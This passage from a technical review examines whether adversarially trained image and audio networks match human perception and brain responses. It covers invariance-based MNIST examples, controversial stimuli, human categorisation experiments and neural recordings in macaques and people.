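The white bar is a small change by the L0 norm but the largest possible one by L∞. The greyish 7 avoids such a large L∞ change by altering more pixels, each by a smaller amount. It is closer to the original than the low-contrast 1 is by all three norms, even though only the low-contrast 1 is still a 1.

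In 2019, Jacobsen described a simple classifier that makes this mistake. It first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects accuracy, and most L∞ changes below 0.5 don't change the answer. But this step also turns the greyish 7 back into exactly the original 1, which makes the two images metamers.

### Digits that people relabel

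A year later, the same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They took 100 test digits and looked for small changes that would give each one a new label. For each digit, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized training digits from other categories to find the closest match.

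In the L0 version, the program grouped the pixels that clearly differed into clusters and tried adding combinations of clusters to the test digit. A generative model scored how plausible each result was as a digit. The successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels. In the L∞ version, the program moved every pixel towards its value in the other digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Because the procedure did not use the networks under test, the researchers could test every network on the same images.

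Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The reported success rates were 55% for the L0 images, 21% for L∞ changes of 0.3 and 37% for L∞ changes of 0.4. Changes of 0.4 made by hand succeeded much more often, at 88%. The papers define success as at least 70% of people agreeing on a new label, but the rates in the text of the 2019 paper are only 48% for the L0 images and 14% for L∞ changes of 0.3. The higher figures probably include images for which the new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70%.

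The researchers then compared the networks' answers with people's, using only the program's images that had changed category.

| Images | Standard-trained | Adversarially trained, L∞ budget 0.3 | Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 changes | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞ changes of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞ changes of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

Three other robust networks also agreed with people less often than the standard-trained one on every set. But the gap depends on the choice of standard-trained network. The standard-trained network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, so it did no better than some of the robust networks.

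Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in a more controlled experiment. They trained one architecture with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 agreed with people less than a standard-trained one on images altered by 0.3 or more, even though it had little protection against ordinary attacks of 0.3, under which it classified only 6% of digits correctly. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, later found a similar decline on hand-altered digits, where adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 reduced their network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%.

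A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave 96 of the 100 program-altered digits their original labels, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, agreement was 12%, about chance. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which may be wrong after the change.

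### Why no single budget is right

The general argument uses the smallest change to an image that would make people put it in a different category. Tramèr and colleagues call the size of this change ε*. Suppose that the greyish 7 is the closest such image to the 1, so ε* is 0.4 by the L∞ norm. A network trained with a smaller budget might still misclassify the low-contrast 1, which is 0.45 away. A network robust up to 0.45 will classify that image correctly, but it will also classify the greyish 7 as a 1.

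This argument assumes that people's labels are fixed, that the norm places some harmless change further away than a harmful one, and that training achieves the intended robustness. If so, robustness within a budget can't guarantee the right answer for both images. A network with a small budget might still read the low-contrast 1 correctly for some other reason.

A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict, but finding one is as hard as recognition itself. If a measure always placed images of the same category closer together than images of different categories, one example per category would be enough to classify any new image by finding the nearest example.

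A network can ignore such differences and still be accurate on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the collection contains few images like the greyish 7, if any. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case with two features. People look at the first, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The second is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the dataset. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A network that relies only on the second feature therefore still matches the dataset's labels almost perfectly under attack, even when the attacker changes what people see.

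The number of bright pixels is one such feature in MNIST. It helps to identify an 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Such features are too robust, unlike the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

Training on rotated and shifted digits should make misleading features less useful. In the experiments, it increased agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less than a standard-trained network did.

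### From digits to photographs

Training budgets are much smaller for photographs than for digits. The usual L∞ budget for digits, 0.3, is about ten to twenty times the 8/255 or 4/255 common for ImageNet. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while a typical training budget is 3. If every colour value in a square patch changes by 0.3, a distance of 19 covers about 37 by 37 pixels and a distance of 3 covers about 6 by 6. The conflict between harmless and harmful changes therefore exists for photographs too, but the usual L2 budget is too small to replace most objects this way.

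Carefully chosen changes can have more effect than replacing an object. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs and asked people to choose among nine categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. That budget is still ten times the one usually used in training.

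For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 may already be too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of the images produced by a strong attack with this budget no longer fit their labels. The attack targeted an adversarially trained network, and attacks on such networks tend to alter features that people can see. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats changes of this size as imperceptible, which may be reasonable for most images, but the human study suggests it isn't true of all of them.

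Evidence from ImageNet networks is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed one photograph into another, for example a goose into a terrier, while keeping the network confident that it showed a goose. At each step, they calculated the direction towards the terrier photograph, removed the part that would alter this confidence, and then made a small correction to restore any confidence lost. Both a standard-trained ResNet50 and one adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 labelled close copies of a terrier photograph "goose".

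By the similarity measure LPIPS, the final images were further from their targets with adversarial training than with standard training, both for a ResNet50 (0.057 compared with 0.002) and for a vision transformer (0.219 compared with 0.024). On this test, adversarial training reduced the networks' blindness somewhat. However, when the researchers blended each starting photograph with pairs of these final images, average confidence in the starting category was higher with adversarial training for the ResNet50 (0.83 compared with 0.56) but lower for the transformer (0.59 compared with 0.68).

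Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes that matter. Their measurements support this for ResNet50 on the blended images, but not in general. They also didn't ask people to label the blends, some of which may still have looked like the starting photograph.

At the perturbation budgets used for ImageNet, adversarial training probably gives few images a label that people would reject. It could still do harm, because in the digit experiments networks also became less sensitive to changes much larger than their training budgets allowed.

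### Adjusting the target to what people see

One remedy is to change the label whenever an attack changes the category. Rauter and colleagues asked ten people to label 500 altered digits and used the most common answer for each as its training label. Training on these digits after ordinary adversarial training greatly weakened the network's protection against attacks, but training on them together with ordinary adversarial examples worked better. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combined training raised agreement with people on hand-altered digits from 57.9% to 71.0% but lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks from 88.9% to 79.0%.

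Labelling every perturbed image by hand would be impractical for larger datasets, because the attacks change throughout training. Addepalli and colleagues therefore estimate what people would see. They wanted networks to withstand L∞ changes of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but some attacks of that size make a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still teaches the network to label such an image "frog". In one widely used method, doubling the allowed change from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%.

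Their method trains normally up to three quarters of the maximum budget, then alternates between two kinds of attack. In one, a penalty based on LPIPS keeps the altered image visually similar to the original, and the network has to keep its prediction. The other has no such penalty, so it may change what people see. For these images, the target is a weighted average of the network's predictions for the original and for a version that is usually more strongly altered. For example, if the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the other version, and the original has a weight of 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The network may therefore become less certain as the frog changes.

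With a large network, this raised accuracy at 16/255 from 30.9% to 35.3% under attacks chosen because they tend to preserve the category. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the network's answers match people's when the category changes. The method relies on LPIPS and the network's own predictions instead of human labels, so it may preserve some of the network's mistakes.

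Addepalli and colleagues also found that low-contrast images tend to lose their category at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which suggests the budget should vary from image to image. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only images that still fit their original labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also puts preserving an image's meaning ahead of staying within a norm. In its experiments, ResNet50 networks fine-tuned on images with geometric masks generalised to structural variations in the masks, but not to different colours.

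### Why metamers can still become more recognisable

These results are compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. The altered digits stay within a set distance of the originals, while the metamer search starts from noise and can end far from the original photograph. A network can become less sensitive to changes that stay close to an image and still stop confusing photographs with distant, noise-like images.

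The tests also differ in which responses have to match. A metamer has to match all the activations at a stage, while an altered digit only has to receive the same label. Suppose a network gives the original digit a score of 5 for "1" and 1 for "7", and gives the greyish 7 scores of 3 and 2. It labels both images as a 1, but because the scores differ, the images are not metamers even at the final stage. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction between their results and those of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that images with matching activations in robust networks tend to look alike.

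The size of the budget also affects which features training favours. In the earlier linear classifier, training with a budget of 0.1 favoured the strong feature, which people use, because an attacker could reverse only the weak ones. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can also reverse the strong feature, whose value is 0.5, so training favours any feature the attacker still cannot reverse, whether or not people use it.

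The photograph experiments used budgets that usually leave visible objects intact, while many of the digit experiments used budgets large enough to change a digit. This probably explains much of the difference between their results, though even small budgets did some harm with digits. Researchers could test both effects in the same ImageNet networks by asking people to identify metamers and to label photographs in which a small but important detail has changed.

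## Whether adversarially trained networks categorise images as people do

A network can have metamers that people recognise and still draw the boundary between two categories in a different place from people. An observer's category boundary consists of the images at which the answer switches, for example from "dog" to "cat". No experiment can map an entire boundary, but researchers can use a network to predict which changes to an image will alter people's answers, or find images on which networks disagree and see which network's answers match people's.

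### Changing what people see

Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs with four versions of ResNet50: one with standard training and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one experiment, they used projected gradient descent, the search method used in adversarial training, to move each photograph away from its correct category. In another, they moved it towards each of eight other categories in turn. The search used no data from people.

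The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, turtle and insect. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which revealed how often a participant answered without paying attention. If someone guesses blindly on a share γ of trials, the corrected rate for a category is

p = (p′ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

where p′ is the measured rate. The average γ was 4.9%, which would turn a measured 57% into 59%, so the correction matters little.

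Most of the changes had an L2 size of at most 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over an image shifts every colour value by about 20 of the 256 levels. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random changes of this size raised people's error rate only slightly, from 11.6% for unaltered photographs to 13.4%. Changes designed with the standard-trained network also had very little effect. The changes mentioned earlier, which disrupted about 90% of people's answers, were designed with the network trained with a budget of 3.

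When the search aimed at a particular category, participants also chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The network-guided search was much more efficient than mixing in a real photograph of the target category, which did not work. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a blend of roughly 77% of the original and 23% of the target photograph, and people kept seeing the original.

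The method also worked on images unlike the training photographs. When it started from everyday pictures collected from the internet and social media, people chose the intended category 55% of the time. When it started from pure noise, they did so 70% of the time, although some of the results were unconvincing as pictures. Noise contains no competing object, so a faint trace of a bird may be enough to make "bird" the best of nine options. In a test with a budget of 20, the disruption was about the same at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

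The network adversarially trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective at steering people towards a chosen category than the one trained with a budget of 3, but raising the budget to 10 brought no further gain. Networks trained with L∞ perturbations were also significantly less effective.

These results are strong evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on features that people use too, but the networks' category boundaries still differ from people's. Because nobody can compute an attack on a person directly, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same kind, trained from different starting values. Image changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's categorisation as much as the second network's.

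### Keeping one score while changing the rest

Gaziv's experiment concerns changes that affect a network's output, whereas Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for large changes that barely affect it. They start with a reference image, such as a photograph of a cup, and the final-layer unit that computes the score for "cup". They then search for an image that keeps this score close to its original value while making the activations at an earlier stage as different as possible from those the reference image produces.

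The search needs no gradients, so it could in principle also work on neurons in a living brain. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm proposes 50 lists of 4,096 numbers, and a network trained to produce natural-looking images turns each list into a picture. One picture ranks above another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. For example, a picture that changes the earlier stage by 300 and the score by 2 ranks above one that changes them by 250 and 3. This rule doesn't rank it against a picture with changes of 350 and 4, so the algorithm prefers the one with the smaller change in score. The algorithm then proposes new lists similar to those that produced the best 30% of pictures, and the search runs for up to 500 rounds.

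Tausani and colleagues applied this to a standard-trained ResNet50 and one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. Changing the pixels directly mainly altered brightness and contrast, changing a middle stage of the network altered texture and colour, and changing a late stage tended to alter the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people saw the images for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a blank screen and then visual noise, and chose among 12 categories. Overall, they recognised images from the adversarially trained network better than those from the standard-trained network. This advantage shrank as the search moved from the pixels to later stages, because recognition of the adversarially trained network's images fell, while the standard-trained network's images were most recognisable when the search changed the late stage.

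Twelve other networks (six architectures, each trained both ways) showed a similar narrowing. The table gives the average share of images they classified correctly.

| Stage changed | Networks doing the classifying | Images from standard-trained ResNet50 | Images from adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Standard-trained | 40% | 84% |
| Pixels | Adversarially trained | 22% | 94% |
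| Middle | Standard-trained | 48% | 72% |
| Middle | Adversarially trained | 26% | 86% |
| Late | Standard-trained | 78% | 72% |
| Late | Adversarially trained | 64% | 89% |

Late-stage metamers made from the same photographs gave very different results. The standard-trained classifiers recognised 31% of those from the standard-trained ResNet50 and 99% of those from the adversarially trained one. The findings are compatible because a late-stage metamer has to match every activation at that stage, while the images made by Tausani and colleagues only have to preserve one score. Their method pushes images towards the limit of a unit's tolerance, and metamers stay much closer to the reference by the network's own measure.

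The generator also complicates the comparison because it tends to produce natural-looking images. This may help explain why the standard-trained network's images were so much more recognisable than its metamers. Both networks used the same generator, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them, but it could make such a difference look smaller than it is.

It is also hard to say whether the search changed both networks' activations equally. In the standard-trained network, the late-stage images were 2.2 times as far from their references as two photographs of the same category typically are from each other. In the adversarially trained network, they were 1.7 times as far. The narrowing therefore doesn't seem to come from larger activation changes in the adversarially trained network, although distances in two different networks are only roughly comparable.

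The decline with depth may be specific to L2 training. When the researchers repeated the search on a ResNet50 trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, other L∞-trained networks recognised images from later stages at least as well as those from the pixel search. The researchers did not show these images to people.

### Making networks disagree

Researchers who use adversarial examples usually have to assume that a small change to an image doesn't change the category people see. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed a test that doesn't need this assumption. A controversial stimulus is one that two models confidently put in different categories, so at least one of them must be wrong, whatever people see in it.

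Suppose the aim is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. The image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, the numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The search starts from noise and raises the score by gradient ascent, and the researchers generally required at least 0.75. They also changed the models' outputs so that the probabilities didn't have to add up to one, which meant a model could give a high probability to several digits or to none.

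Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They too could report several digits or none. The researchers correlated each of nine models' probabilities with each person's ratings. For comparison, they calculated how well the other participants' average ratings predicted each person's, which sets a realistic target for a good model.

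The best model was generative. A network adversarially trained with L2 perturbations came fourth, behind another generative model and a model that checks its answer by reconstructing the image. The L∞-trained network was in the significantly worse group, along with the standard-trained networks.

Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10. Sixty people rated 840 controversial images in two batches, along with ordinary photographs. Of seven models, a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are predicted these ratings best. The two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the standard-trained ones. On the controversial images alone, Golan and colleagues found no significant difference between the hybrid and the adversarially trained networks. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people did.

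The comparison supports the idea that adversarial training brings networks closer to people, at least for small photographs, and that modelling the images themselves may also help. However, each experiment included only two adversarially trained networks, and the models differed in architecture too. The best digit model reportedly doesn't scale up to CIFAR-10, let alone ImageNet.

### Four robust networks and 1,008 images

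Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to ImageNet. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four had been adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and they classified 42% to 62% of photographs correctly under a strong attack within that budget.

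In the earlier work, images generated to make two robust networks disagree often contained nothing people could recognise. Such images reveal a difference between people and networks, but are less useful for finding where each draws the boundary between two real categories. Reznik and colleagues therefore generated their images with BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet to produce pictures of requested categories. Their search adjusts 130 numbers, of which 128 determine the details of the picture and two set the mix of the two requested categories.

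Suppose one network should see a lion and the other a race car. The search minimises

−ln p₁(lion) − ln p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 0.33. If they are 0.99 and 0.1, it is 2.31, so convincing only one network isn't enough. An evolutionary algorithm tries 22 candidates per round, for up to 500 rounds.

Four networks form six pairs, and with eight categories there are 56 ways to assign different categories to the two networks in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so ten people judged each image. They chose between the two networks' labels, without a time limit, and indicated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

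| Predicting a participant's answer from | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further adversarially trained networks, average | 67.3% |
| One other participant | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants, on images targeting one of the four networks | 85.0–86.8% |

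People clearly saw something in these images and largely agreed on what it was. Even on images that all ten participants put in the same category, the targeted networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak but significant correspondence with people, and the transformers showed none.

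### Why the targeted networks score about 50%

Part of the near-chance result follows from arithmetic. The two targeted networks always give opposite answers, and participants must choose one of those answers, so every response matches exactly one of the two networks and the pair's agreement rates add up to 100%. Each of the four networks was a target equally often, so their average agreement rate had to be 50%, whatever participants chose. The reported rates of 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% do average 50.0%.

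The experiment could have detected a network that matched people's choices. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating participants whose answers followed one network's preferences, with enough randomness that they agreed with one another about as much as real people did. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images that targeted it. In the real data, no network came close to those scores, and within the six pairs people's answers split no more unevenly than 58% to 42%. None of the four networks can therefore be a correct model of the average person's choices.

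The simulation doesn't reveal how a good but imperfect model would score. The toy network that answers "bear" when x1 + x2 is positive helps here. Suppose again that people see a bear whenever x1 is positive, and add a second network that answers "bear" when x1 − x2 is positive. The two networks disagree whenever x2 is larger than x1, ignoring signs:

| Input | First network | Second network | People |
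|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | Bear | Not a bear | Bear |
| (3, −5) | Not a bear | Bear | Bear |
| (−3, 5) | Bear | Not a bear | Not a bear |
| (−3, −5) | Not a bear | Bear | Not a bear |

Each network agrees with people on two of the four inputs. When x1 is the larger number, both networks always agree with people. If the two situations are equally common, each network agrees with people 75% of the time, but only 50% of the time on a test restricted to inputs where the networks disagree with each other. Two networks that agreed with people on 99% of all images could also score 50% on the rare images they classify differently.

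The figure of about 50% therefore does not estimate how often a robust network disagrees with people. It does show that all four networks make many errors that a search can find. On most of these images, people agreed on an answer that one of the two networks contradicted, and the fairly even split means that the errors did not all come from one or two of the four networks.

The 17 further networks provide a fairer estimate because nobody selected the images based on their answers. Nobody selected them based on the participants' answers either, so the networks' 67.3% agreement with a participant can reasonably be compared with the 81.3% agreement between two participants. The difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Individual networks ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, so even the best was well below the human average.

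This estimate is also biased, because two robust networks disagree on the images, and an untargeted network that resembles one of them will tend to repeat its mistakes. Reznik and colleagues excluded seven networks that were too closely related to the targeted ones, but several of the 17 still had the same basic architectures. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs, where robust networks and people disagree less.

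The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. This fits the evidence from metamers that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, and suggests that adversarial training leaves many of them in place. Agreement with people was not significantly related to a network's size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its accuracy under attack, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

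All 21 networks in the experiment were adversarially trained, so the results can't show whether that training improved agreement with people on these images. The researchers have published the images and the responses, so others could test standard-trained networks on them. A complete comparison would also need images on which standard-trained networks disagree, since the existing images exploit weaknesses particular to adversarially trained networks.

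### Different boundaries, shared directions

Adversarially trained networks can steer people's answers effectively and still categorise many images differently from people. The toy networks do both. Take the input (2, 0), which both networks and people call a bear. The first network's score falls fastest if x1 and x2 decrease equally, and it reaches zero at (1, −1), when each has dropped by 1. People still see a bear there, but they stop seeing one when x1 has dropped by 2. The network's attack therefore also works on people, but the change has to be twice as large.

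The attack on the second network lowers x1 and raises x2. It also changes how people categorise the image, but only after a change twice as large as the network needs. Attacks on either network can change what people see because both networks give weight to x1. The networks disagree with each other because they give opposite weights to x2, which people ignore. If a standard-trained network relied almost entirely on features people don't see, moving an image across its boundary would hardly change x1.

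Gaziv and colleagues searched for the image changes that most affect a single network's answer, which for a robust network usually involve features that people use. A search for controversial stimuli instead favours features that affect one network's answer but not the other's, so features that both networks share with people contribute little.

Reznik and colleagues also point out that adversarial training doesn't directly constrain how a network responds to images outside the small region around each training photograph. BigGAN's pictures don't have to lie near any photograph. But the most effective changes in Gaziv's experiment were up to ten times the size of the training budget, and people still responded to them. Networks can therefore still resemble people outside the trained region, though the training doesn't guarantee this.

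The type of robustness may also contribute to the contrast. Gaziv's strongest results came from networks trained with L2 perturbations. All the networks in the ImageNet disagreement experiment were trained with L∞ perturbations, which produced weaker effects on people in Gaziv's tests. Searching for images that several L2-trained ImageNet networks classify differently from one another would show whether those networks place their category boundaries closer to people's.

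## Whether adversarially trained networks predict brain responses better

A person's choice of category shows only the outcome of visual processing. With brain recordings, researchers can also compare a network with the processing that leads to that choice. Neuroscientists were ranking networks this way well before the metamer test existed.

### Predicting responses to natural stimuli

Researchers usually present the same images or sounds to a network and to a person or monkey. They record the response of neurons or, in functional MRI (fMRI), of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue whose activity the scanner tracks through changes in blood oxygen. They then predict each response from the activations a1, a2, …, an at one stage of the network:

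predicted response = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b

A regression fits the weights on some of the stimuli, and the score measures how well the predictions match responses to the others. A stage often has far more activations than there are stimuli, so many studies use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

These scores no longer separate networks well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks had correlation scores within 0.1 of one another for high-level visual cortex.

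The two-weight networks from earlier show how networks with different invariances can get the same score. Network A averages x1 and x2, while network B computes 2·x1 − x2, which gives the same output on natural inputs, where x1 = x2. Suppose a neuron fires at ten times the average of x1 and x2. With a regression weight of 10, both networks predict its response to every natural input perfectly. But for the input (3, 4), B outputs 2 and predicts a response of 20, when the actual response is 35. A benchmark of only natural inputs would not detect this error.

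Feather and colleagues checked whether networks with more recognisable metamers predicted brain responses better. For 26 vision networks, they used Brain-Score results for four areas of the macaque visual cortex: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. For 17 auditory networks, they used fMRI responses from eight people. They found no significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests.

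The correlations were far below the maximum that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the measurements, so noise alone doesn't explain why they were so low. The small number of networks is a greater limitation. Even without correction for multiple comparisons, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 among 26 networks, or 0.48 among 17, to be significant. The study could therefore have missed a moderate relationship, but brain scores still can't replace the metamer test.

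### How far a small change moves a neuron

An alternative is to test neurons with deliberately altered images. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly small perturbations affect individual recording sites in IT. For each image, they looked for the perturbation within an L2 limit that changed a site's response most. A site's sensitivity is the average of these changes over images, divided by the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered images. For example, an average change of 10 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 20 give a sensitivity of 0.5.

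The researchers could not calculate gradients for a monkey's brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to responses at 21 sites and used this model to design perturbations. They showed the perturbed images to the monkey and used the new responses to improve the model. The attacks became steadily more effective over six days of recording. With a perturbation budget of 1, they changed responses 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second.

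Units near the end of a standard-trained ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true sensitivity of IT is probably higher than measured, because an attack designed with an imperfect model can miss the most damaging perturbation. Adversarial training therefore brings the units' sensitivity much closer to that of monkey IT, but more robustness would eventually make the units less like neurons.

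When asked whether two images were identical, people detected the smallest perturbations, of size 1, with 51% accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet perturbations only slightly larger than 2.5 could typically make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to images from its most preferred one. Guo and colleagues suggest that a population of neurons or a later brain area may correct for such changes, or that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than it seems.

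Networks and neurons can be equally sensitive but to different changes. Some evidence on whether the changes match comes from how Guo and colleagues chose their starting model. They compared layers of ResNet50 networks trained with different adversarial budgets on three criteria: overall similarity to IT, linear prediction of its responses, and how well perturbations aimed at a layer also affected IT without any fitted map. The same layer of a network trained with a budget of 2 scored best on all three, but the candidates differed most clearly on the perturbation test.

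### Steering neurons with synthetic images

If a model captures what a group of neurons responds to, researchers should be able to use it to change some responses without changing others. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) attempted this in six experiments with three monkeys, reported in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the responses and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

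The researchers measured responses in units of σ, the standard deviation across natural images, after adjusting for correlations between sites. They split each change in the sites' responses into a part along the intended direction and a part at right angles to it, which is the side effect. Suppose the goal is to raise only the first of three sites, and the responses change by 3, 0.6 and 0.8. The intended effect is 3. The side effect has a length of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Because there are two unintended directions, the researchers would divide this length by √2 to get about 0.7.

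In four experiments with ten target directions each, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ, or 2.6 times the side effect. This is a large change, since a range of 4σ covers nearly all of a site's natural responses, yet the alterations to the images looked nearly imperceptible. The side effects varied from image to image and partly cancelled out when averaged over images, which made the intended effect 4.9 times the side effect.

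The model predicted stronger and more precise effects than the experiments produced, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the network has the wrong invariances. Gaziv and colleagues also simulated a monkey whose "neurons" were units of the network itself. Even when they used a very large set of images for fitting, precision was only a fifth of what the model predicted. Errors in the fitted map could therefore explain much of the shortfall. The main experiments show that a robust network can steer IT neurons, but they don't show that robustness makes this possible, because they included no standard-trained network for comparison.

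Prince and colleagues made the missing comparison between a standard-trained and an adversarially trained ResNet50. They recorded from face patches, regions of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. After they fitted both networks to responses to 800 photographs, the networks predicted responses to other photographs about equally well. They then chose the five most reliable sites and altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps, which should have lowered or raised a site's response by predictable amounts.

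In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 for images made with the robust network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. Each network had its own images in this test, so one set might have contained changes that were easier to see. To compare the networks on the same images, the researchers made new images that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

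The difference is large and appeared in both monkeys, but it comes from five sites per monkey and one network of each kind. Reznik and colleagues report that a 2026 preprint from Prince's group also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks.

### Sounds on which two models disagree

A study of human hearing provides similar evidence on a larger scale. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared a standard-trained speech network with a version trained on adversarially perturbed cochleagrams. It used ridge regression to fit both networks to fMRI responses from two earlier studies, in which a total of 30 people listened to natural sounds.

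The two networks predicted responses to new natural sounds almost equally well. Their predictions were also nearly as similar to each other as those of a single network fitted on two different sets of sounds, so responses to natural sounds like these can do little to show which network is the better model.

The researchers therefore synthesised a set of sounds for which the two models' predictions were uncorrelated. For every voxel, they optimised the sounds to push the covariance of the predictions towards zero and the variance of each model's predictions towards five times its value for natural sounds. The higher variance was meant to make the brain responses stand out from the scanner's noise. For example, one model might predict responses of −1, −1, 1 and 1 to four sounds, and the other −1, 1, −1 and 1. Both sets of predictions vary, but their correlation is zero.

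The synthesized sounds included warbling tones, dense noise and sounds resembling speech. To check that the sounds would also work for other people, Skrill and colleagues calculated the models' predictions for 20 people whose data they had not used in the synthesis. In nearly every voxel of every person, the models' predictions were less correlated with each other than for natural sounds.

They then scanned six new people. For natural sounds, the two networks again predicted brain responses almost equally well. For the synthetic sounds, the robust network did slightly better than it had on natural ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, report that the robust network predicted responses substantially better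 than the standard one in every region of auditory cortex they tested.

The method does limit how well both networks can predict the same responses. If two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the same response can't add up to more than 1, so if one network's correlation is 0.8, the other's can be at most 0.6. But the method doesn't determine which network predicts better, or require the other to score near zero. The study's main limitation is that it compared only one pair of networks.

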